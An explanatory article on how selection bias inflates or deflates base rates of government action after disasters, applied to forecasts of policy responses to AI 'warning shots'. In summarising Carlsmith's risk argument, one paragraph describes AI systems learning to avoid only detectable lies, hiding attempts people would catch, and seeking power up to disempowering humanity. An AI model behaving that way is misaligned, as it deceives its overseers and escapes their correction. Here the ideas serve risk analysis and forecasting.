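# Selection bias in base rates drawn from historical disasters and the policies that followed

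## From disaster histories to a probability in a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often include an estimate of how likely governments are to act after a serious AI accident. AI has only a short record of accidents, so forecasters tend to base the estimate on older disasters, such as the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) or the COVID-19 pandemic. They recall a set of disasters and calculate the fraction that led to new laws or rules. This fraction is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. If 6 of 10 past industrial disasters brought new safety laws, the base rate is 60%, and the forecaster then adjusts it for how AI differs.

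The 60% depends on which ten disasters are on the list. Selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering a sample depends on the result under study. Histories of disasters are prone to it because a disaster that changed the law is easier to recall than an equally deadly one that changed nothing. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a disaster, what counts as government action, and how much of that action would have happened anyway.

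### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people working on health care and transport policy in the United States. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the three parallel streams in his theory. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds the solutions that advocates and experts propose. The politics stream consists of the party make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the public mood as politicians perceive it. When advocates join all three, a window of opportunity opens briefly and a proposal can reach the crowded government agenda. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event. It affects the problem stream by drawing public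 and official attention to a problem, which statistics alone often fail to do.

On this account, whether a disaster leads to a law depends partly on political conditions. The same accident may lead to legislation in a year when a bill is ready and the governing party wants it, and to nothing in another year. A base rate taken from past disasters therefore averages over those conditions as well as over disasters.

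Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises, disasters, powerful symbols (the CAT scanner, for instance, came to stand for the rising cost of medicine) and the personal experiences of policymakers. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposed dropping symbols and personal experiences because they do not happen at a definable time and place. Only this narrower usage is workable for counting events.

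Thomas Birkland had already supplied a definition suited to counting in 1997. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and he defined a *potential* focusing event by five features:

- it is sudden;
- it is relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community;
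- policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The definition of a potential focusing event doesn't depend on what happened afterwards, so it includes earthquakes that politicians ignored as well as those that led to a new building code. Birkland calls his theory "retrodictive" because researchers learn how much attention an event drew only by watching its effects, which he looked for in the two years that followed. A list of potential focusing events, unlike a list of events famous for having focused attention, can therefore supply the denominator for a base rate, which is the full set of events that could have led to a response, including those that did not.

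Attention and policy change are also different outcomes. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, reported that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. DeLeo and colleagues conclude more cautiously from his work that many disasters fail to set off the mobilisation that usually goes with agenda change. The claims may differ partly because "most focusing events" and "many disasters" need not refer to the same set. School shootings in the United States capture the agenda but do not often lead to new policy, whereas the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

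COVID-19, which is often cited in arguments about AI, does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, according to DeLeo and colleagues. They found that the pandemic profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media, but that it was not sudden, did not surprise experts, and was not confined to a single region.

Writers on AI use "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger visible, though their definitions vary. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires a public display of misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also requires the event to be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected if society is to react, which makes the idea similar to Birkland's.

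### Where arguments about AI need the number

Arguments about AI risk often take the form of a chain of conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of a response R given an event E, written P(R | E), is the probability of R among only those cases in which E occurs:

P(R | E) = P(R and E) / P(E)

The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later one, given that the earlier ones happened.

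The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a chain of this kind while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the period to 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% |
| Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% |
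| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

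Carlsmith discusses society's reaction under "Correction", his term for people noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. He expects warning shots, including misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in contained environments, but thinks relying on them is overoptimistic. People may recognise a problem without solving it. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that they would detect. More capable systems should also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts people will catch. Even if the danger is widely understood, some companies or states may continue for profit or advantage. He compares this with climate change, which remains unsolved although the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

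He also finds reason for hope in the thought that high-impact incidents would likely lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changed safety standards, and might bring globally coordinated bans that otherwise seem out of the question. His historical examples include the nuclear accidents that contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries like the United States, which he considers plausibly harmful on balance. He relies on well-known cases and does not count them.

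Carlsmith gives no separate figure for this societal-response premise, which concerns whether society notices and corrects the danger in time, but includes it in two of his six premises. He attributes the 35% chance that the fourth premise is false partly to an adequate response to earlier warning shots, and partly to limits on the systems themselves and developers' ordinary incentives to avoid huge losses. For the fifth, he allows that the world might "get its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage. That threshold is high enough that an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, which cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars on the figures he cites, would still leave time for a response before the fourth premise came true.

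To roughly bound the effect of the unstated figure, suppose that the whole 35% represented an adequate response to warning shots, which overstates its share. A forecaster who thought such a response twice as likely would lower the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 30%, and the final product would fall from about 5% to about 2.4%.

Some writers doubt that a warning shot would change developers' behaviour unless governments acted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the common prediction of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI and models developers as players in a winner-takes-all race. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares the two positions, and a greater fear of disaster gives that player little new reason to slow down. In the model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to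 make players and regulators change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability. If that is right, nearly all the benefit of a warning shot depends on the response rate, which is the share of harmful events of a stated kind that a response follows within a stated time. However, the result depends on the winner-takes-all assumption, and a developer that expected to survive in second place would have more reason for caution.

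### A forecast with four factors

An explicit calculation appears in the comments on a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large readership in AI safety. The post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2022), argues that COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars without leading to a global ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or transmissible in order to study them. Soares expected governments to do worse on AI, because few people have a stake in gain-of-function research, while the economic forces behind AI are enormous.

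On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* listed other cases: the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the Nunn-Lugar programme for securing former Soviet weapons, and asteroid tracking. On LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that COVID-19 was only one example and put the hope of sane government behaviour on advanced AI at "10%?". He asked for the three best examples, judged by similarity to AI and by the competence of the government's response. Such examples could show that governments sometimes succeed at hard tasks, but not how often, because the search would leave out the failures.

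Eli Lifland, a forecaster who posts as "elifland", answered with numbers. His question was whether one or more warning shots would tip the outcome from doom to a flourishing future, assuming that doom would follow without them. He divided it into four factors:

- 75% that at least one warning shot happens. Lifland counted generously here, since an event that made people afraid of AI might serve even if it misrepresented the danger that most worries safety researchers.
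- 50% that the AI alignment and effective altruism communities have a good plan for reacting to it. He doubted that very good plans existed yet.
- 35% that these communities have enough influence to get the plan executed. He noted that a drastic plan might need much more influence than a modest one.
- 5% that the executed plan tips the outcome, given doom as the default.

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

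Lifland opens his comment by warning that he wrote and forecast quickly and that the numbers are very rough. He calls the 5% a "quick gut-level guess". None of the four estimates comes from a count of past events.

A historical response rate would enter the chain at the second and third factors, which multiply to 17.5%, the chance that, once a warning shot has happened, a good plan exists and someone carries it out. Because the factors multiply, an error in that figure changes the result by the same proportion. The result would be 1.3% if the figure were 35%, and 0.19% if it were 5%. A historical rate is also a loose match for this figure, because in counts of past disasters any new law usually counts as a response, while Lifland's chain requires a good plan from one particular group of people.

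Thomas Larsen, commenting on the same post, estimated a less than 10% chance of a warning shot, about an 80% chance that civilisation would then move resources to safety and grow more cautious about new capabilities, and about a 70% chance that this shift would be enough. Multiplied together, these give less than 5.6%. Oliver Habryka offered to bet against the 80% estimate, which is more than four times Lifland's 17.5%. Much of the gap between Larsen and Lifland may come from what they count as a response, since Larsen had in mind mainly AI researchers changing their own priorities, which he thought easier to bring about than a change in government policy.

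### Three quantities that look alike

A statement such as "disasters lead to regulation" can refer to the chance that regulation follows a disaster, the chance that a disaster preceded a given regulation, or how much a disaster raises the chance of regulation. These quantities differ in an invented example in which ten countries run chemical plants over the same two years. Six have a serious accident at the start of the period, and three pass a new plant-safety law before it ends.

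| Country | Serious accident | New safety law within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | No |
| 7 | No | Yes |
| 8 | No | No |
| 9 | No | No |
| 10 | No | No |

Of the six countries with an accident, two passed a law, so the response rate is 2/6, or 33%. Of the three countries that passed a law, two had an accident beforehand, so the chance that an accident preceded a given law is 2/3, or 67%. A historian who starts from important safety laws and looks back for their origins will find the 67%. The two figures are linked by Bayes' rule:

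P(accident | law) = P(law | accident) × P(accident) / P(law) = (1/3 × 6/10) / (3/10) = 2/3

Accidents are common in this example and laws are rare, so most accidents are not followed by a law, even though most laws are passed after an accident.

Calculating the rise requires the background rate, which is how often the same policy change occurs in comparable periods without such an event. One of the four accident-free countries, country 7, passed a law, so the background rate is 25%. The rise is 33% minus 25%, or about 8 percentage points. It measures the effect of the accidents only if the two groups of countries were otherwise alike. With so few cases, a single law can also change the result greatly. If country 7 had not passed its law, the rise would have been 33 points.

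Replacing Lifland's 17.5% with each of the three figures gives forecasts of 2.5% (using the 67%), 1.25% (using the 33%) and 0.3% (using the 8 points), an eightfold spread from the same ten countries. The 67% is the wrong number for both Lifland's argument and Carlsmith's. Lifland needs the 8-point rise, because he asks what a warning shot would change in a world otherwise headed for doom, and that world already includes any law that would have passed anyway. Carlsmith needs the total chance of an adequate response in the circumstances he describes, because a law that prevents the damage makes his fourth premise false whether or not an accident prompted it.

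Each figure in the example also depends on choices that a one-line forecast leaves out. The example used ten countries, but a writer working from memory might have had only countries 1 and 2 and a response rate of 100%. The denominator was six accidents, and a lower bar for "serious" would have enlarged it. The coding rule, which is the written definition of what counts as an event or a response, included a new safety law within two years but excluded an official inquiry or a bigger inspection budget. The background rate came from four countries over the same period, and a different comparison could have changed it. To apply any of the results to AI, a forecaster must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case belongs, and explain why AI belongs with chemical plants and not with nuclear reactors, pandemics or commercial software.

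## How remembering the disasters that changed policy inflates the response rate

Suppose 200 serious industrial accidents happened in some period and a new law followed 20 of them, so the true response rate is 10%. A forecaster working from memory recalls 90% of the accidents that led to a law and 10% of the others. That makes 18 accidents with a law (90% of 20) and 18 without one (10% of 180), so the response rate appears to be 50%. This estimate is five times too high even though the forecaster remembers the facts of each recalled accident correctly.

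### The recall formula

Let N be the number of events and p the true response rate. Let *a* be the chance that the forecaster recalls an event that led to a response, and *b* the chance that the forecaster recalls an event that did not. "Recall" here covers anything that puts an event on the list, including a search through books. The list will contain, on average:

events with a response: N × p × a

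events without a response: N × (1 − p) × b

Dividing the number with a response by the number without one gives the odds of a response. N cancels, which leaves:

observed odds = true odds × (a / b)

In the example, the true odds are 20/180, or 1/9, and a/b is 90%/10%, or 9. Multiplying the two gives observed odds of 1, meaning one case with a law for each case without, so the observed response rate is 50%.

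The recall rates affect the estimate only through their ratio, a/b. A forecaster who recalled 45% of the accidents with a law and 5% of the others would have nine of each and also arrive at 50%. A longer list drawn from the same sources reduces chance error but not the bias.

The table gives the apparent response rate for several true rates and recall ratios.

| True response rate | a/b = 1/3 | a/b = 1 | a/b = 3 | a/b = 9 |
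|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 13% | 30% | 56% | 79% |
| 60% | 33% | 60% | 82% | 93% |

A forecaster can correct the response rate for this bias by estimating how much more likely a disaster is to be recalled if it changed policy. Suppose the forecaster recalls ten industrial disasters, six of which brought new safety laws. The observed odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5. If disasters that brought new laws are three times as likely to be recalled as those that didn't, the true odds are 1.5 divided by 3, or 0.5, which is a rate of 33%. If they are nine times as likely to be recalled, the true rate is 14%.

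Modest preferences can produce a ratio nearly as high as 9 because they multiply. A journalist covers an accident, a historian picks it out of the coverage, and a writer on AI picks it out of the histories. If each of them is twice as likely to select an accident that led to a law as one that didn't, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a true rate of 10% looks like 47%.

### Why a response makes an event easier to recall

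A law gives people a reason to keep mentioning the event that led to it. Anyone who explains the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 will probably start with the *Exxon Valdez*, and lawyers and regulators will still be reading such explanations decades later. Far fewer people read about a spill that left the law unchanged.

Researchers strengthen the effect when they start from existing rules and look back for their causes. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report on global AI governance, argues that durable governance regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow systemic failure. It cites three crises:

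- the Chernobyl disaster, which brought agreement on international nuclear safety norms;
- the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks;
- the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, after which governments strengthened their national cyber authorities.

A search that starts from regimes misses any banking crisis or cyberattack after which nothing changed. This makes *b* zero in the formula, so the apparent response rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. Chatham House concludes only that an AI crisis "could create a narrow opening" for cooperation. Three examples are enough to support that claim, but they don't show how likely such an opening is.

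Memory adds another bias. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) described what psychologists now call the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or the reverse, and most judged that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. An online essay on Read the Sequences, also titled *Availability*, recounts a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. Participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, which in fact killed about sixteen times as many, and that homicide was more common than suicide, which was in fact twice as frequent.

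Neither study tested how well people remember disasters that led to laws, so neither gives a value for a/b. But the findings suggest that forecasters may feel that disasters usually bring new laws mainly because such cases are easy to recall.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) applies the idea to whole societies. In an availability cascade, people hear others discussing a danger, take the discussion as a sign that the danger is serious, and discuss it further themselves. Some join in mainly because expressing doubt would damage their reputation. Legislators may then respond to the alarm with a law. The publicity that helps produce the law also makes the event memorable, so if two chemical leaks did equal harm, the more publicized one could be more likely both to lead to a law and to be remembered. On this account, a/b can exceed 1 even when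 nobody picks a case because of its law.

### Selection on the outcome in political science

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades, because scholars who want to explain revolutions or rapid economic growth tend to study countries that had them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested influential arguments based on such cases against wider sets of cases.

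Some researchers argued that repressing labour helps developing countries grow. They had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly under governments that tightly controlled workers. Geddes scored each country's repression from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (for example, banned or wholly controlled unions) and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. She then included all developing countries with World Bank data, except high-income oil exporters, communist states, very small countries and those with long civil wars. In this larger group, repression accounted for 7% of the variation, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly.

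Geddes's second test is more relevant to disasters because it concerns what follows a shock. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, along with a few contrasting cases, and argued that foreign military pressure had contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crisis. Among nine Latin American countries whose landowners and villages broadly fitted Skocpol's description, Geddes found eight defeats in war that had involved invasion or loss of territory. A revolution followed within twenty years of only one, Bolivia's defeat in 1935. Counting from the defeats therefore gives a response rate of 1 in 8, or 12.5%, even though foreign pressure preceded all three of Skocpol's revolutions.

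Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, disputed both tests. Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states without a colonial past and had explicitly excluded Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba, so revolutions in Latin America may have had different causes. On growth, they noted that Geddes's result was unexpected, because restricting a sample to cases with high outcomes normally makes a cause look weaker, and she had found a stronger relationship in the fast-growing region. They suspected that different choices about which countries to include and how to classify Chile, Argentina and Uruguay would bring the two results closer.

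Their objections weaken Geddes's conclusions about causes more than her point about counting. Even if Skocpol was right about why her three revolutions happened, her cases cannot show how often foreign pressure leads to revolution. The figure of 1 in 8 measures that rate, though only for nine countries and one definition of pressure.

Collier and Mahoney illustrated the direction of this bias with invented data in which the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause. When they kept only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, on a scale that runs to 200, the slope dropped to 0.18. A case with little of the cause gets into the restricted sample only if something else has pushed its outcome up. Likewise, a minor accident gets into a collection of law-changing disasters only if the circumstances were unusual, for instance because a bill was already before the legislature. Someone who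 studies that collection will underestimate how much the death toll matters. Selecting on the outcome therefore makes responses look more common, and severity less important, than they are. A forecaster who makes both errors will be most overconfident about the response to a small AI incident.

Geddes's East Asian sample shows that a list can be biased even if nobody chose the cases by their outcome. Specialists chose the countries by region, but this came close to choosing them by outcome, because income per person grew by an average of 5.2% a year in East Asia, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

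Severity can also inflate the response rate in a list of disasters. Suppose that 20 of the 200 accidents killed many people and the other 180 killed few, and that a law followed 10 accidents in each group. A forecaster recalls 90% of the deadly accidents and 10% of the rest, regardless of whether a law followed. The list then holds 18 deadly accidents, nine with a law, and 18 lesser ones, one with a law. The apparent rate is 10/36, or 28%, against a true rate of 10%. Among the deadly accidents alone, the recalled rate is 9/18, which matches the true rate of 50%. A forecaster can remove this part of the bias by naming the class of event in advance and keeping to it.

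### What a few well-chosen cases can establish

The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that researchers can learn nothing about the causes of an outcome by studying only cases that share it, and advised against such studies. Collier and Mahoney thought this too sweeping. When little is known about an outcome, close study of one or two examples may produce better concepts and measurements than a shallow survey of many. Such studies also generate explanations that other researchers can test, and they can rule some out. For example, if one country passed a new safety law without a condition thought necessary for such laws, that condition is not necessary.

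Researchers who work this way often trace causes within a case. A historian of the Oil Pollution Act can use committee records to find out which members of Congress changed position and whether they did so after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. This evidence can support the claim that the spill ended the deadlock. Collier and Mahoney value the method but deny that it overcomes selection bias, since more detail about an unusual case does not make the case typical. They also warn about "complexification based on extreme cases". A researcher who looks closely at extreme outcomes often finds a distinctive combination of causes behind them, and may wrongly treat it as the general rule.

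Selecting cases by their policy outcome also doesn't invalidate claims about necessary conditions. To test the claim that safety laws pass only after accidents, a researcher should start with the laws, and a single law that no accident preceded would refute it. Even if the 20 laws in the example were the only safety laws of the period, and an accident preceded every one, the response rate would still be 10%. Chatham House makes a looser claim of the same type, that regimes rarely come from foresight alone. Testing it fairly requires a full list of regimes, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which governments negotiated before any major disaster in either place.

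Case studies of disasters that changed policy cannot establish how often disasters change policy, because that frequency also depends on the events the studies leave out. Even detailed evidence about Chernobyl does not show how many other accidents there were or how governments reacted to them.

### Famous failures and quiet successes

The bias can also make governments look less responsive than they are. Some disasters are famous because governments failed to act on them, and campaigners have reason to keep citing those disasters. COVID-19, which Soares offered as evidence that governments would fail on AI, is famous partly because of such a failure.

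Successful responses can be dull. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its requirements for operator training and emergency planning, but few people outside the industry could describe those changes. After a smaller accident, a regulator may amend one technical standard, and only the firms that must comply will notice.

Suppose regulators changed a rule after 120 of 200 accidents, a true rate of 60%. A forecaster recalls 20% of those 120, because the changes were obscure, and 60% of the other 80, because critics kept complaining about them. Accidents that led to a rule change are therefore one-third as likely to be recalled as the others. The forecaster's list has 24 accidents with a rule change and 48 without, which understates the response rate at 33%.

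Whether remembered cases inflate the response rate may depend on what the forecaster counts as a response. Major statutes are easier to remember than inaction or minor rule changes. A list of remembered cases could therefore overstate the chance of a landmark law but understate the chance of any government action at all, so it would be a mistake to correct every historical estimate downwards.

### Choosing cases with different outcomes

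Some writing on AI governance tries to avoid one-sided lists by including failures. To learn when warning shots lead to international agreements, a writer can choose crises that are well documented, limited in time, often cited in debates about AI, and varied in how much cooperation followed. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 together meet these criteria.

The outcomes vary. Three Mile Island led to no treaty. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance. The Montreal Protocol came in 1987, two years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. COVID-19 led to the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which took until 2025 and lacks direct enforcement powers.

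Comparisons like this can show that a fast binding agreement is possible, and that severity alone is not enough to produce one. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international nuclear event scale but led only to a non-binding action plan. The differences also suggest conditions that may help: an existing body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and a ready solution.

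The design cannot yield a response rate because the writer chose the cases to include different outcomes. Three of the four crises led to a binding agreement, but adding a fifth would change that 75% to 60% or 80%, depending on which case the writer chose. Picking cases that people often cite in debates about AI also carries over any recall bias in those debates.

The evidence for the conditions is thin as well. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations. A writer who already knows that governments signed a treaty may also be quicker to conclude that their interests were compatible. The conditions should be treated as hypotheses and tested on cases that weren't used to come up with them.

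### A statistical correction and the number it requires

Selection by outcome is a standard method in epidemiology, where researchers compare patients who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended it for political events such as wars. Their data on pairs of countries since the Second World War had 303,814 observations, and the pair was at war in 1,042 of them, or 0.34%. A researcher who keeps all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs loses little information and can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

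The correction works on a logistic regression, which models the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of a response) = β₀ + β₁x

Here x is a feature of the event, such as whether it was severe. The slope β₁ measures how much that feature matters, and β₀ sets the overall level. When a researcher samples properly by outcome, the estimate of β₁ remains sound in large samples and only β₀ is wrong. King and Zeng's "prior correction" subtracts the following amount from the estimate of β₀:

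ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

τ (tau) is the share of all events that led to a response, and ȳ is the same share in the sample. The quantity in square brackets is the observed odds divided by the true odds, which equals a/b in the recall formula.

To see the correction at work, suppose that 48 of the 200 accidents were severe. A researcher studies all 20 accidents that led to a law and a random 20 of the 180 that did not. On average the counts would be:

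| Set of accidents | Severity | Law | No law | Share with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | Severe | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| All 200 | Less severe | 8 | 144 | 5% |
| Sample of 40 | Severe | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Sample of 40 | Less severe | 8 | 16 | 33% |

In the sample, the odds of a law are 3 for severe accidents and 0.5 for the others, so severity multiplies the odds by six, as it does in the full set. The sample's percentages are far too high. With τ at 10% and ȳ at 50%, the correction divides the odds by 9, to 1/3 for severe accidents and 1/18 for the others. These odds correspond to probabilities of 25% and about 5%, as in the full set.

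The researcher has to supply τ from outside the sample. Without any explanatory variable, the correction just returns τ. Dividing the sample odds of 1 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 9, which is the 10% that the researcher put in. King and Zeng also describe a method that reweights the cases, but it needs τ too. Scholars of war can calculate τ because they have lists of wars and of countries. For a forecaster interested in disasters, τ is the overall response rate, which is the number the forecaster lacks.

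A range for τ can still be useful. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, accepts lower and upper bounds for τ. It doesn't correct for selection by outcome if the user leaves τ out. If a forecaster knew only that τ was between 5% and 20%, the corrected rate for severe accidents in the example would be between 14% and 43%.

The correction also assumes that the researcher has either all the cases with each outcome or a random sample of them. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, because the patients also differ in their readiness to seek care. A forecaster makes a similar error by taking the successes from histories of legislation and the failures from memory, because the failures people remember are likely to be severe. If 15 of the 20 accidents without a law were severe, instead of the 4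 expected in a random sample, the odds of a law would be 0.8 for severe accidents and 1.6 for the others. Severity would appear to halve the odds of a law when it actually multiplies them by six, and changing τ would not correct the error.

King and Zeng note that τ can be estimated from a random sample in which the researcher records only the outcome. For disasters, a researcher could draw accidents at random from an official register and check whether a law followed each one, without studying the politics. Like studies that begin from a list of events, this method needs a register that recorded accidents before anyone knew which would matter.

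## Which harmful events belong in the denominator

A forecaster with a complete register of accidents still has to decide which ones to count. Suppose a country's register lists 600 chemical plant accidents over 30 years. Sixty killed or hospitalised someone, and 12 of those killed at least ten people. Over the same period, parliament passed six safety laws, each in response to a different one of those 12 accidents.

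| Accidents counted | Denominator | New laws | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed at least ten people | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Killed or hospitalised at least one person | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All accidents on the register | 600 | 6 | 1% |

All three rates are correct for the accidents they cover. A forecaster would be wrong to apply the rate for one kind of accident to another, for example by quoting the 50% in a forecast about AI incidents that may hurt nobody.

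### Severity, unit, place and period

The table keeps the number of laws at six to isolate the effect of the denominator. In practice, lowering the severity threshold usually adds some laws too. If four more laws had followed accidents that hurt people but killed fewer than ten, the middle rate would be 10/60, or 17%.

A forecaster who doesn't know how severe an AI accident will be can calculate a rate for each level of severity and weight them. In the original example, the rate is 50% for the 12 deadliest accidents and zero for the rest. If an AI accident had a 20% chance of being that deadly, the estimate would be:

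0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0% = 10%

A threshold of ten deaths leaves out many warning shots. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet it is one of the cases writers on AI cite most. Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event would include it, because that definition covers events that reveal the possibility of future harm. A list based on the wider definition would be less complete, since a company can hide a near miss more easily than ten deaths.

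The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one event. Suppose an explosion at one plant starts a fire at the plant next door, a damaged tank leaks the following day, and one new law follows. If the three accidents count as one event, the response rate is 1/1. If they count separately and the law is matched to only one of them, the rate is 1/3. If the law counts as a response to every accident in the previous two years, the rate is 3/3, which treats one decision by parliament as three pieces of evidence. Grouping accidents that share a cause avoids this multiple counting, as long as the forecaster groups accidents that led to no law in the same way.

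Some researchers count country-years instead, so that one country observed for 30 years supplies 30 cases. This count includes years without harmful events, which are needed to calculate a background rate. It also changes the response rate. If the 60 accidents that hurt people fell in 24 different years, and the six laws followed accidents in six of those years, the rate would be 6/24, or 25%, compared with 10% per accident.

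An accident in one country can prompt action in another. Chernobyl was a single accident, but every country with reactors had a chance to respond to it. If 30 countries had reactors and six passed a law, the rate would be 20% per country but 100% per accident, counting action by any country. A forecast about the US Congress should use the rate per country.

Starting a study in 1979 because Three Mile Island happened that year means choosing the first case for its fame. A better starting date is the year the register became reliable. The end date also matters, because recent accidents have had little time to lead to a law. If ten of the 60 accidents happened within the last two years and the forecaster allows two years for a response, those ten should be excluded. If all six laws followed earlier accidents, the rate becomes 6/50, or 12%.

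### Events that count only because officials reacted

A definition becomes circular when events qualify because officials reacted to them and a forecaster then uses those events to predict official reactions. A forecast about AI policy has this problem. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, held a two-day workshop for professional forecasters and AI experts. In *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, Aldred (2023) reported the participants' median estimates. They put the chance that the United States would restrict the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and at 10% otherwise.

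About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question, so one participant changing an answer could move a median noticeably. Aldred cautions readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

A footnote defines a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that triggers a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). The official can be a head of state, a cabinet member, a foreign minister, a national security adviser or a secretary of state. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage, which helps explain why participants gave an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 but only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by then.

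The chemical accidents show what such a definition does to a response rate. Suppose ministers expressed concern about 15 of the 60 accidents that hurt people, and all six laws followed accidents among those 15. The rate is then 6/15, or 40%, for accidents that worried a minister, but still 10% for accidents that hurt people. The two are linked through the chance of a statement, S:

P(law | accident) = P(S | accident) × P(law | accident and S) + P(no S | accident) × P(law | accident and no S)

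= 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 0% = 10%

The workshop's 30% is therefore usable, but a forecaster who starts from a harmful AI accident first has to estimate how likely it is to draw a statement. If half of such accidents drew one, and the workshop's 10% applied to the others, the chance of restrictions would be 20%. This adjustment is rough because the 10% also covers futures with no AI accident.

The gap of 20 points doesn't measure the effect of a catastrophe either. A government that already worries about AI is more likely both to comment on an accident and to restrict computing power, so some of the gap would exist even if accidents changed nobody's mind. The definition is practical, though, because anyone can check whether a minister made a statement, while the damage from an AI accident may be disputed for years.

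Another of the workshop's answers limits how likely participants can have thought an early catastrophe. They gave a 15% chance of restrictions on computing power by 2027. If they meant the same policy, the chance by 2025 could not be higher than that. With q as the chance of a moderate catastrophe before the 2025 deadline:

10% + 20% × q ≤ 15%, so q ≤ 25%

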